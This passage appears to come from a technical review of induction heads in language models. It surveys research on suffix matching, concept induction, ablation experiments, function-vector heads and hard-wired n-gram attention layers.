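An earlier experiment had found signs of longer matching in a two-layer, attention-only model trained on web text. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, tested which tokens its two induction heads depend on. Path patching feeds a different text into selected routes through the network and measures how much the loss changes. On a scale where 0 per cent is as inaccurate as assuming that the heads don't matter and 100 per cent reproduces the original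 loss on every example, they got these results:

| Input to the induction heads | Tokens left intact | Proportion explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values | only the token attended to | 86.2% |
| Query | only the current token | 72.6% |
| Keys | only the token before the one attended to | 55.8% |

A pure one-token induction head would score close to 100 per cent in every row. Matching two tokens requires one more token in the query and one more in the keys, and those are the two rows with the largest shortfalls. The figures don't show which earlier tokens matter, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that tokens further back were useful to the keys. Kissane and colleagues point out that both heads in the small model matched longer strings, whereas GPT-2 Small divides the work between two heads.

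### First, last or every earlier occurrence

If a phrase has occurred several times, a head can also favour some occurrences over others. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave a line from Shakespeare's *Richard III*, repeated seven times, to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a public model with 1.5 billion parameters. They looked at the induction heads in layer 15:

- Head 1 attended mostly to the latest earlier repetition.
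- Head 6 attended mostly to the first.
- Head 4 divided its attention about equally among all of them.
- Head 7 did the same as head 4, but also attended to the tokens around each successor.

Head 4 resembles a statistical induction head, which averages over all matches, while heads 1 and 6 must also use position or order to favour one match over the others.

Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the words of the third repetition, which kept every word but usually changed the one that followed it. A head that matches one token would still attend to these new successors, while a head that matches two or more would not attend to most of them. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to the scrambled copy, which suggests that they use more than the current token. These observations come from one phrase in one model, so they show that such differences exist but not how stable they are across texts.

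### A task in which one token is ambiguous

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, turn this into a systematic test. They take a few random tokens from a model's vocabulary and arrange them in several fixed orders, called chunks. With three tokens, the chunks could be a b c, b c a and c b a. The sequence repeats these chunks in random order. The token after c is a in the second chunk and b in the third, so the model has to use the tokens before c to predict it.

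In the experiments, each sequence had 256 tokens, made up of four eight-token chunks that each occurred eight times. A harder version used four chunks of four tokens and arranged them in four different orders to form four larger blocks, so the token after a chunk depended on which block the chunk was in. The first three models tested, Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the context alone.

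Saanum and colleagues identified each model's induction heads with the usual repeated-token test and checked where they attended. In the simpler task, a head should attend to a successor of the current token inside an earlier copy of the same chunk. Some induction heads in the later layers, which Saanum and colleagues call adaptive, increasingly did this as the sequence went on. Others in earlier layers, which they call static, spread their attention over successors from all the chunks.

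Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced the two smaller models to chance level and made the largest do much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The induction heads as a group are therefore necessary for the task, although this test doesn't separate the adaptive ones from the static ones.

A head can appear to learn within a sequence even if it always applies the same rule. When a chunk first occurs, there is no earlier copy to find, so a suffix-matching head with fixed weights would start badly and improve once every chunk had appeared. Improvement with repetition doesn't by itself require a prediction-error signal, though Saanum and Schulz suggested that one might be involved in a similar experiment.

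The simpler task doesn't require a head to recognize whole chunks either. A pair of neighbouring tokens from one chunk has a 1/8 probability of also occurring in another random ordering of the same eight tokens, and three tokens in a row have a 1/56 probability. With four chunks, two tokens from inside a chunk identify it about 67 per cent of the time, and three tokens about 95 per cent, ignoring chance matches that straddle two chunks. A head that matches three tokens would get most of these positions right.

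In the harder task, choosing the next chunk requires information from before the current one, so a suffix match would have to cover more than four tokens. Saanum and colleagues found induction heads that did this too.

### The heads that supply the context

To find out where the adaptive heads get their information about the context, Saanum and colleagues averaged each attention head's output over a chunk and trained linear probes on it to detect whether the chunk was the same as the previous one. For several heads, the probes were right more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The equivalent test for the larger blocks worked less well, and only in later layers. Saanum and colleagues call the heads that carry this information context matching heads.

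Two of these heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B have simple attention patterns. Head 13-4 (layer 13, head 4) always attends to the previous token, and head 14-8 attends to several of the preceding tokens. Head 13-4 has the pattern of an ordinary previous-token head, but it can copy more than the previous token. If earlier heads have stored the token two positions back at the previous position, head 13-4 can copy that token too, like the chained copying heads in the small network trained on random automata.

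To test the connection, Saanum and colleagues disabled head 13-4 and measured the effect on head 14-3, an induction head in the next layer, using 84 random sequences with three possible chunks. Head 14-3 still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose those from the right chunk. Because it could still find successors, some other head must supply the identity of the previous token, while 13-4 supplies the wider context.

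In a broader test, Saanum and colleagues disabled all the heads whose probes had scored above 85 per cent. The model's accuracy dropped sharply, and its induction heads attended to the right chunk less often. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads with low probe scores did much less damage. They repeated the main experiments on Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B and got similar results.

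This is more direct evidence for a suffix-matching circuit than the evidence from GPT-2 Small, because it connects the matching to particular copying heads. It is weaker evidence that the matched suffix has a fixed length, because nobody varied the number of matching tokens one by one for these heads. The probes decode whether two chunks are the same, but a head could also represent each chunk as a single label, and the later head would then compare labels instead of tokens.

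A test in English makes a pure suffix match less likely. The prompt describes a visit to San Antonio, where the writer saw the Alamo, and another to San Francisco. It ends with the writer realizing, after seeing the Alamo, "how much I liked San". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adaptive head 19-3 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while the static head 2-3 attended to both about equally. Results were similar across 16 such sentences, each tested with its two options in both orders.

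Matching a longer suffix doesn't help here, because the word before "San" is different each time ("visited", then "and", then "liked" at the end), so both candidates match only one token. The useful clue is "Alamo", several words earlier. Head 19-3 had also done well on the random chunks, so it can apparently use different kinds of context depending on what earlier layers provide. It is better described as an "induction head with context-dependent keys and queries" than by a suffix length.

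### Matching on both sides of a gap

In the models discussed so far, a head can only compare text that comes before the token to be predicted, but masked diffusion language models also use the text after it. They start from a text in which many tokens are replaced by a mask symbol and fill them in over several steps. To study how these models repeat text, Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small attention-only versions with one to three layers on web text, along with left-to-right models of the same size.

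The test used 256 random tokens followed by an exact copy, with some tokens masked. The induction score is how much higher the correct token's log probability is than in a sequence that doesn't repeat. One-layer models stayed near zero. The two-layer diffusion models reached 4.13 when the intact copy came first and 4.07 when it came second.

Their circuit has two branches. In the first layer, one head copies into each position the token on its left, and another copies the token on its right. In the second layer, several induction heads compare these copied tokens at the masked position with those at other positions, and copy the token from the position that matches. For example, if the text contains "x a y" and later "x [mask] y", the masked position and the position of a both have x on the left and y on the right, so the induction heads copy a.

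This differs from the usual induction circuit in two ways. A masked position doesn't contain the token that belongs there, so the query has to come entirely from copied neighbours. The comparison also needs no one-step offset, because the neighbours are in the same positions around the gap as around the token that should fill it.

Catruna and Radoi measured the length of the match directly by making only a short stretch around the gap agree with the source:

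| Matching tokens on each side | Induction score | Factor on the right token's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 2.28 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 4.29 | 73 |

The circuit uses a window of five tokens, with two on each side of the gap, because longer matches added almost nothing. The second neighbour nearly doubles the score, but the heads that copy it seem less important than those that copy the direct neighbours. Disabling one of these heads lowered the score by 0.4 to 0.7, compared with about 2 for a head that copies a direct neighbour.

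An earlier passage can influence the prediction even when it matches the context on only one side of the gap. Catruna and Radoi built prompts in which one earlier passage matched only on the left and another only on the right, and the model gave the two candidates nearly equal probability. When they disabled the head for one side, the prediction shifted towards the candidate from the other side. An induction head's highest match score always paired left neighbours with left neighbours or right with right, so individual heads specialize in one side and the network combines their results.

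This case has the clearest length limit of all these cases, and the models learned it from real text. But several heads together make a soft match on two sides, rather than a single head comparing a suffix. When only the left side was visible, the two-layer diffusion models scored 2.23, lower than the 3.46 of their left-to-right counterparts. The models are small and have no feed-forward layers, and Catruna and Radoi tested the circuit only on random tokens. They expect models with more heads and layers may learn a wider window.

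### Concept induction heads

Suffix-matching heads, which compare several tokens but need to copy only one, are easy to confuse with heads that copy longer units, because a repeated word often consists of several tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that copy whole words by meaning, called concept induction heads.

A tokenizer may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". An ordinary induction head copies these pieces one at a time. To find heads that copy more, Feucht and colleagues ran a model on a string of random tokens followed by a word, with the whole sequence repeated once. They took one head's output from the position just before the word's second occurrence and inserted it into a run in which the first half had different tokens. Then they gave the model the first piece, "w", and checked whether "ax" had become more likely.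 If the head carried only the next token, "w", its output should not make "ax" more likely.

The experiment covered 1,024 names and phrases in four models with about seven or eight billion parameters, including Llama-2-7b. Some heads clearly raised the probability of the second piece. The largest effect for random tokens was at least three times smaller, which suggests that these heads carry meaningful units rather than arbitrary strings.

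When the next word spans several tokens, as "windowpane" does, token induction heads attend to its first token and concept induction heads attend to its last, where models tend to gather information about the whole word. Some heads do both.

Disabling the top concept induction heads made Llama-2-7b worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense tokens. When the top token induction heads were disabled instead, it failed to copy nonsense tokens but kept the other abilities. The model could still copy English words after either intervention, because it can use either kind of head to do so. Results were similar for two of the other models but less clear for Pythia-6.9b.

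With 32 token induction heads disabled, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The content that concept induction heads copy doesn't depend on the language. When Feucht and colleagues took the output of these heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation of "niño" and inserted it into a Japanese-to-Chinese translation, the model produced the Chinese word for "child".

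Concept induction heads offer another explanation for some apparent long matches in ordinary text, though none of this measures how much context such a head matches before it copies. If two matching tokens are pieces of the same word, replacing one of them destroys the word, so a head that recognizes words would stop responding just as a two-token head would. For head 5.1 in GPT-2 Small, the test with random tokens is evidence against this explanation, because random strings contain few words. Both explanations may be partly true of the head's behaviour on ordinary text.

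### Matching on features in Claude models

Researchers at Anthropic have studied much larger models, but their 2025 work doesn't describe a head that compares an exact string of several tokens. *Progress on Attention*, an informal update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports induction on surnames, on syllables in words that begin with C or K, and on words for directions. These matches are more complex than a comparison of single tokens because of what counts as the same, not because of the number of tokens.

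The closest case is in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025), which breaks down attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku by pairs of features. An attention score is a dot product, so if the vectors at both positions are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. One of the paper's prompts mentions an "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue".

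Two pairs of features contribute to the attention on "Sue". One pair links "Mary" at the current position to "token after Mary" at the earlier one. The other links "name of an aunt or uncle" at the current position to the same feature at the earlier one. Each pair adds to the score independently, and combining a feature from one pair with a feature from the other contributes little. The hand-built circuit for k = 2 has the same structure, with one comparison for each place in the suffix and none between different places.

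However, only the first pair compares a token. The second compares a kinship role, so "Uncle Mary" would presumably match nearly as well as "Aunt Mary". Other contributions include a general preference for names. Kamath and colleagues tested the kinship feature on a simpler prompt with "Aunt Sally". When they removed the feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, possibly because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

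Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a similar range in Claude Haiku 3.5. Induction heads in early layers often match literal tokens, while those in middle layers can match translations, antonyms or sounds. In a poem, one of these heads attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", then copied the line break. The researchers also warn that a head's behaviour on a narrow test rarely matches its behaviour on text in general. They tried every year in a fixed sentence and found that one head links the two tokens of a year strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. The same caution applies to heads tested mainly on repeated random tokens.

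Several heads may also match a suffix together. Jermyn and colleagues trained replacements for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each feature in these replacements could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They take this as moderate evidence that models spread attention features over several heads, although Luger and colleagues say they have no confirmed example of this in a large language model. If suffix matching is spread over heads in this way, the network could use a longer suffix than tests of individual heads would reveal.

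## What happens when such heads are removed or built in

The tests on heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 Small show what those heads respond to, but not how much a model relies on heads like them. To measure that, researchers disable a group of such heads and compare the drop in performance with the drop from disabling the same number of random heads. They disable a head by setting its output to zero or by replacing it with its average over many texts. Using the average disturbs the later layers less.

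The heads in a layer share an output matrix that mixes their results, so researchers have to disable a head before this step. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that disabling heads after this step gave effects on copying in GPT-2 that had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.06), and a completely different list of the five most important heads. Accuracy can also hide damage, because it can't fall further once a model gets everything wrong, and near 100 per cent it may not reflect a loss of confidence that leaves the answers unchanged.

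### Labelling patterns without induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. In one task, the prompt contains strings such as "X H X H", labelled "Foo" because two letters alternate, and "Z E W F", labelled "Bar" because the letters are random. The model then has to label a new string. Another task uses pairs of words, such as a fruit and an animal for "Foo" and a piece of furniture and a profession for "Bar". With ten examples in the prompt, the models reached these accuracies, in per cent:

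| Model and task | Full model | Top 1% of heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, alternating letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2, alternating letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

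Guessing gives about 50 per cent, so with about 31 of its heads removed, Llama gained almost nothing from the letter examples. The random heads came from the same layers as the removed induction heads, so the result can't be explained by those layers being more important.

In a second experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. For alternating letters, blocking this in the top 1 per cent of Llama's heads reduced accuracy to 65.3 per cent, almost as much as removing the heads did. In InternLM2, blocking did more damage than removal. With the top 3 per cent of heads, accuracy was 61.2 per cent after blocking and 72.5 per cent after removal. A blocked head must attend to other tokens and may copy something misleading, whereas a removed head contributes only its average output.

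However, these tasks need more than an exact match of the last token. Every label follows a colon, and the prompts contain equally many examples of each label, so a head that averaged what followed earlier colons would produce a tie. Matching a longer exact suffix would rarely help, because the strings are random. The heads must use some information about the pattern itself, as the attention maps also suggest. In one word-pair prompt, Llama's highest-scoring head attended from the final colon mostly to the correct label, and from the last token of "grape" to words that had followed other fruits.

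Crosbie and Shutova measured how much more accurate models were on ordinary classification tasks with ten examples in the prompt than with none. When Llama had to decide whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1 per cent of heads reduced this improvement by 64 per cent, while removing random heads reduced it by 12 per cent. After the top heads were removed, Llama did worse at sentiment analysis with examples than without them. Some tasks, including hate speech detection in Llama, showed no difference between removing the top heads and removing random ones.

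### Continuing from a repeated word

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested the simplest form of induction in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list and measured the probability the model assigned to the word that had followed it in the list. Averaging over 5,000 random orders evened out the effects of the words' meanings.

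A single matching word was a weak cue. The base version of Gemma, which had no instruction training, gave the right successor a probability of 7.1 per cent, and the base versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen gave it less than 0.2 per cent. Removing the 100 heads with the highest induction scores lowered Qwen's probability from 0.17 to 0.03 per cent, while removing 100 random heads raised it to 0.27 per cent. In the instruction-trained version of Mistral, the probability fell from about 4 to 1.4 per cent without the top 100 induction heads and rose to 6.9 per cent without 100 random heads. Base Gemma was the exception because removing random heads also lowered its probability, to 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent without the induction heads.

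Removing heads at random can itself affect the results, so it is not a neutral baseline. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the randomly removed heads normally work against copying. Olsson and colleagues had seen a similar effect when measuring how much a model's predictions improve over the course of a text. Removing most other heads appeared to increase this improvement, presumably because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from the context.

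The effect was much larger on a copying task. The prompt showed lists of 14 different letters, each followed by an exact repeat, and the model had to repeat the tenth list. After producing one letter, the instruction-trained Llama gave the correct next letter with probability 0.98. This fell to 0.28 without the top 50 induction heads and to 0.90 without 50 random heads. The contrast was less clear in some other conditions. The base version of Llama scored 0.54 without 25 induction heads and 0.46 without 25 random heads. The instruction-trained Qwen scored 0.25 without 100 induction heads and 0.00 without 100 random heads.

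This task also requires more than matching a single token. Each letter appears in about five of the nine earlier lists, usually with a different successor, so averaging over all its occurrences would give poor predictions. A pair of consecutive letters is much more specific, with about an 82 per cent chance of appearing in none of the earlier lists. A model could solve the task by matching two letters or by favouring the most recent list, and removing all high-scoring heads at once doesn't show which it does.

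### Single heads and groups of heads

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, removed only the highest-scoring induction head from each of eight small open models and compared the effect on a copying task with the effect of removing each of 24 random heads. The effect was significant in OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. All three significant results had a p-value of 0.04, the smallest possible with 24 random heads (1/25).

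Saldaña Ulloa also removed the whole feed-forward part of the same layer, which did comparable or greater damage. In Pythia-70m, this lowered the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for removing the head. The result fits the idea that feed-forward layers process what the heads retrieve, but the comparison is uneven because the feed-forward part is much larger than one head, and removing it also disrupts whatever else the layer does.

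When removing a single head has little effect, other heads may be performing the same function. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how much GPT-2 Small's loss falls when a string of 128 random tokens repeats. Replacing the outputs of the five known induction heads with their averages removed 60.8 per cent of this improvement. Wang then used the model's weights to find groups of heads that read from the same residual-stream directions that others write to. One group of 30 heads contained all five induction heads, and disabling the whole group removed 94.7 per cent of the improvement. Disabling random groups with the same number of heads in each layer removed only 1.9 per cent.

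Most of the other 25 heads had little effect when disabled individually. Some may supply information that the induction heads rely on, while others may take over when the induction heads fail. The effect of disabling one suffix-matching head could therefore understate how much suffix matching contributes to the model.

### Why these tests do not isolate longer matches

These removal studies select heads by the prefix-matching score or a close variant, which hardly distinguishes one-token matching from longer matching. Heads like 5.1 and 5.5 can therefore fall in the same group, and the results show only their combined effect.

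The randomly sampled control group could also include copying heads, such as 13-4 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. These would have low induction scores even though induction heads depend on them. Including them would make the difference between the two groups smaller.

To isolate the effect of longer matches, researchers would have to sort heads by how many matching tokens they require, then remove each group separately.

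### Function-vector heads

Copying is only one way to use examples. A model can't complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" by copying, because the answer, "Cairo", does not occur in the prompt. It has to recognize the task and apply it to a new case. Function-vector heads carry a representation of the task, and inserting this representation while the model processes a prompt without useful examples can make it perform the task.

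Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find them, they first averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "Greece" might come with "Beijing", and inserted the average output of one head into the model's run on the shuffled prompt. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer y:

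$$S_{FV}(h) = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ h \text{ set to its task average}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both this score and the induction score. But the two scores are correlated, and the top heads by one score typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by the other. Removing high-scoring induction heads can therefore also remove heads that the model uses for the task.

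Yin and Steinhardt separated the two effects by removing induction heads while keeping the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, and then removing function-vector heads while keeping the top 2 per cent of induction heads. They tested each model on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally.

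The results differed when the measure was the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, which is close to the measure Olsson and colleagues used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the two effects were closer in size in larger models. Improving predictions over a long text and learning a task from examples therefore depend partly on different heads.

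The different measures don't explain the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured accuracy with examples. They did not separate the two kinds of heads, so some of the heads they removed may have been function-vector heads. Their tasks also favour copying, because the correct label always appears in the prompt. Blocking the attention pattern did about as much damage as removing the heads, which suggests that retrieving earlier labels was important. They acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether induction heads are the only mechanism involved.

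The two kinds of heads may also have a common origin. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, but no induction head started as a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy makes it easier to learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

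### Training without a reward for copying

If copying is a necessary first step, a model that never learns to copy should also fail to learn tasks from examples. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by changing how a one-billion-parameter model trains. Their method, Hapax, leaves a token out of the loss if the same token followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. This excluded 31.7 per cent of the training tokens.

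After 5,000 steps, the Hapax model continued repeated random strings correctly 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for an ordinary model. A third model, which ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens, reached 93.5 per cent, so the smaller amount of training data does not explain the difference. Only one of the Hapax model's 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8 during training, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

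The Hapax model could still learn from examples. On 34 tasks that require a new answer, its average accuracy was 19.5 per cent, compared with 20.6 for the ordinary model. In some prompts, the right answer still appeared because another example happened to share it. When Şahin and colleagues excluded these prompts, the Hapax model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1. Function-vector heads also formed in the Hapax model and remained important for these tasks, so they do not seem to need strong copying to develop first.

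Hapax affects suffix matches of every length, because every longer match is also a one-token match. It is a broader intervention than removing a few high-scoring heads, but it doesn't separate long matches from short ones either. Hapax not only removes the reward for copying but also trains the model to avoid earlier continuations, because only new continuations count in the loss after a repeated token. In the Hapax model, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the score of the correct token on repeated text, compared with two in the ordinary model.

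### Grown and looped models

The balance between the two kinds of heads also depends on how a model gets its layers. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models of the same depth, trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The dense model had three billion parameters and 36 separate layers from the start. The grown model started with four layers and was grown to 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers from its middle. The looped model had 28 layers and ran eight of them twice.

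Function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning tasks from examples in all three models. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, performance fell more in the grown and looped models than in the dense one. When removing one kind of head, they kept the top heads of the other kind, as Yin and Steinhardt had done.

With 9 per cent of the heads removed, the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off after the beginning of a text, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing over the 4,096-token context. Losing induction heads eventually did more damage than losing function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the dense model. The growing effect would be expected if induction heads collect evidence from the context, because longer texts contain more earlier occurrences to match, especially of longer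 suffixes.

The grown model may rely more on induction heads partly because growth copies them. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network.

### Building suffix matching into a network

The opposite experiment is to add suffix matching to a network and see whether its predictions improve. Zhou and colleagues' hybrid networks tested hand-built layers on variable-order chains, but in *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek and colleagues also did this for models of ordinary text. Their hard-wired heads compare the tokens directly and spread their attention evenly over all positions that follow an earlier copy of the current suffix. Training cannot change this pattern. It only changes two matrices that determine how the network uses the result:

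$$\text{output}_t = W_1 h_t + W_2 \sum_j A_{tj}\, h_j$$

Here h is the vector from the previous layer, and A contains the fixed attention weights.

Akyürek and colleagues first added these heads to two architectures that keep a compressed summary of the past instead of attending to each earlier token, RetNet and GLA. They trained the networks on 2,500 examples of their task with random automata. Accuracy is the proportion of predictions that the automaton allows, and distance is the total variation distance from the true probabilities:

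| Lengths of the built-in matches | RetNet distance | RetNet accuracy | GLA distance | GLA accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.392 | 0.800 | 0.624 | 0.526 |
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.814 | 0.302 | 0.819 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.229 | 0.925 | 0.211 | 0.929 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.217 | 0.940 | 0.207 | 0.946 |

An ordinary transformer had a distance of 0.203 and an accuracy of 0.926, so both architectures nearly matched its distance and exceeded its accuracy. For RetNet, the second matching token raised accuracy much more than the first. Each row also adds parameters, but size alone would not easily explain why the third length helped so much less than the second.

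For ordinary text, they trained models with 340 million parameters on seven billion tokens. In each model, they replaced the second layer and the second-to-last layer with a set of three hard-wired heads, for suffixes of one, two and three tokens. Each set included feed-forward parts and had as many parameters as a standard transformer layer. The test perplexities were:

| Architecture | Original | Matches of length 1 only | Matches of lengths 1, 2 and 3 |
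| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RetNet | 16.55 | not tested | 15.86 |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.54 | 15.24 |
| Transformer | 16.96 | not tested | 15.82 |

The comparison within GLA shows the effect of matching longer suffixes most clearly. One-token matching lowered perplexity by 0.11, while using all three lengths lowered it by 0.41. Both versions had the same number of hard-wired heads, so the difference comes from the length of the matches.

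The transformer improved most, by 6.7 per cent, although it is the only one of the three whose own attention layers could have formed such heads. These results show that suffix matching helps predict text, but not that it develops naturally. They may suggest that the ordinary transformer had not learned enough of it, since adding a mechanism a network already has should help little. Akyürek and colleagues draw this conclusion for models of this size. Size alone can't be the obstacle, because GPT-2 Small, which is about a third as large, has a head that responds mainly to matches of two or more tokens. More training might therefore have reduced the improvement.

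*N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) uses the same kind of head outside language modelling, building one into a transformer that learns from a record of earlier actions and rewards. The aim is to make training more stable and reduce the data it needs. Image observations are rarely identical, so the method first converts them into a limited set of codes that the head can compare.

*Lngram* (2026) also uses exact matching of short strings, but to look up information in a learned memory. Its network converts internal vectors into discrete symbols and uses strings of these symbols as lookup keys. The memory handles fixed local patterns learned in training, not matches within the current text. This lookup lowered perplexity on long texts and left more of the network's layers free for other processing.
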